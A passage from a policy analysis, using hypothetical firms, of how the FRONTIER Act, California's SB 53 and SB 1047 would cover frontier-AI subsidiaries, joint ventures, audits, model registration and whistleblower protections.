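Duplicate compliance is easier to avoid. P and S can share one framework and one set of tests, and P only has to confirm that S followed them. J's owners may have different frameworks and would need to choose one, and the owner with the stricter rules might lose that negotiation. That owner would still have the right to stop the work, although using it against a business partner could be expensive.

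The objection about trade secrets is strongest in a joint venture, where the other owner may be a competitor. J's test results could reveal how J trained its model, and a description of a dangerous capability might help a criminal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer could restrict copying and note-taking and make auditors read sensitive material on its premises. The same rules would work for J, which could let only one or two reviewers from each owner see the results.

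The FRONTIER Act would also let companies remove secrets from anything they publish, provided they explained the kind of material they had removed and sent the government a complete copy. Readers of the public version couldn't tell if a company had removed too much, so for some reports the bill would let federal and participating state officials ask for a review of redactions they considered too broad.

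P probably won't want to tell X how many operations it used either, since developers often keep this number secret. A confidentiality agreement should be enough protection, because X's researchers came from P and X needs the number to determine whether the law applies to it.

### Keeping track of companies and models

The clause will achieve little if P's safety staff don't know which companies and models it covers. They can start with the list of subsidiaries that P's tax and accounting staff already have, but would need to add joint ventures, companies P might control through a minority stake, and outside companies that hold the weights of P's models.

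P also needs a list of its models and large training runs, including unreleased models and failed runs. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* for a government version of this list, which Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in July 2023. Before offering a frontier model in a country, a developer would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, which tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any safety standard.

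Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the model's registration to quickly stop companies from using it.

Hadfield expects registration to make developers keep better internal records of what they are building. P could keep such records without waiting for a law. But the proposal concerns models that a developer wants to offer in the national market, so T's model might never appear on the register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that uses a model only internally should also have to check that the model is registered.

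The FRONTIER Act's registration rule applies earlier, because a large developer could not develop a frontier model without filing a current statement. The statement would identify the developer's main owners, its US offices and three contacts. It would not list the developer's subsidiaries or models, so the government would not learn from it which companies P owned.

P can check its list of models against its computing records. Suppose P's data centre records and cloud bills show 500 million chip-hours in a year, and the projects on its list account for 350 million. T's run took about 139 million chip-hours, so the unexplained 150 million would be enough to train an unlisted model of the same size. The gap may come from idle chips or hundreds of small experiments, but someone should check. J rents its own computers, so P would need to ask J for its bills as well.

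Every model on the list should have one named person responsible for it. That person should know which framework applies, who ran the latest tests and who has the authority to stop the work. J's owners should agree on a single name. If P and the other owner each list the other as responsible, comparing their lists before training begins would reveal the problem.

The lists will go out of date whenever the company changes, so P should repeat the check before it buys or sells a company, takes on a partner, moves a research team or gives a model's weights to someone else. An event like SpaceX's takeover of xAI should also prompt a check, since xAI's framework still named only xAI LLC four months later. Lawyers already work through a list of conditions before closing a deal, and P could add the safety reviewer's signature to that list. Moving a team inside the company may involve no lawyers,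 so P would also need a regular check, perhaps every three months.

### What an audit can miss

An outside audit that checks only whether a company followed its own framework won't cover any unit the framework leaves out.

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with its framework. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied, describe any important deviations, and assess whether the senior staff in charge had enough authority. The framework must apply to "each frontier model of such developer", so P could not leave out T's model. S's model most naturally belongs to S, so if P's framework didn't mention it, the auditor could correctly report that P had complied in full without asking about S.

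The auditor's access has the same limit. P would have to provide whatever the auditor reasonably needed, but if P's framework leaves out S, an audit of P's compliance with it may not require S's records.

The final text of California's SB 1047 would instead have had auditors check compliance with the law's own requirements, including the duty to take reasonable care, so a developer could not have narrowed the audit by rewriting its framework. The auditor would still have examined one developer at a time, so an audit of P would not necessarily have included S. SB 53 does not require audits. Legislators considered requiring them from 2030 but dropped the idea, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

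The FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would require very large developers to hire a licensed outside body, whose task differs from the auditor's. At least once every six months, this body would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and handling of risk reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. The assessment would explicitly include risks from internal use.

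This assessor could criticise P's framework for leaving out S, especially if P could move dangerous work there. It would also have a reason to, because the government would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The assessor might still be unable to examine S's model. Only a very large developer would have to give the assessor access, and under the bill's literal wording S is not even a large developer. If P refused to get the records from S, the assessor would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The government would then at least know about the gap and could ask P about it. Correcting the bill's definition of an affiliate would make S a very large developer, so S would need its own assessor.

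An ordinary auditor could do something similar if the law required one extra page from P. That page would list every entity in which P had a substantial stake and every large training run it had paid for or supplied with chips. The auditor would check the list against P's accounts and report any entity or training run that no framework covered.

### Who can safely report a gap

An employee may notice an uncovered model before an auditor does. SB 53 protects employees who report such problems only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these "covered employees" can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain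 people inside the company.

Whether this protection covers a subsidiary's staff depends on what the subsidiary does. S is a frontier developer, so its safety staff are protected. If P had another subsidiary that only ran data centres, that company would not be a frontier developer, and its employees probably couldn't rely on SB 53. The engineers who train S's model may not be protected either, unless managing these risks is part of their job.

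Contractors lost their protection while the bill was going through the legislature. The committee's analysis lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to satisfy opponents. An outside specialist whom P hires to test a model for dangerous capabilities may therefore have less protection than P's staff, even if the specialist knows more about the model than most of them do.

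California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap by barring any employer from punishing an employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. An employee of the data-centre company could use it to report that P had broken SB 53. It would be less useful if S's model were dangerous but nobody had broken a law. Because the law binds the employer, a testing firm that employed the specialist couldn't punish the report, but P might respond by ending the firm's contract.

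Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. J wouldn't have to provide one if it counted as small.

SB 1047 would have protected far more people. Its definition of an employee included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of catastrophic harm. Contractors' staff could have used the developer's anonymous reporting process, and the protection would have extended to reports about dangerous models below the law's threshold. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no whistleblower section. It would let the public report safety incidents confidentially, but it would not stop an employer from punishing an employee who made a report.

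A law could instead protect anyone who works on a frontier model, whoever employs them, and forbid the developer from cancelling a contract in retaliation. That would cover an engineer whom the outside owner had lent to J. The engineer might be the first to realise that neither owner had tested the model.
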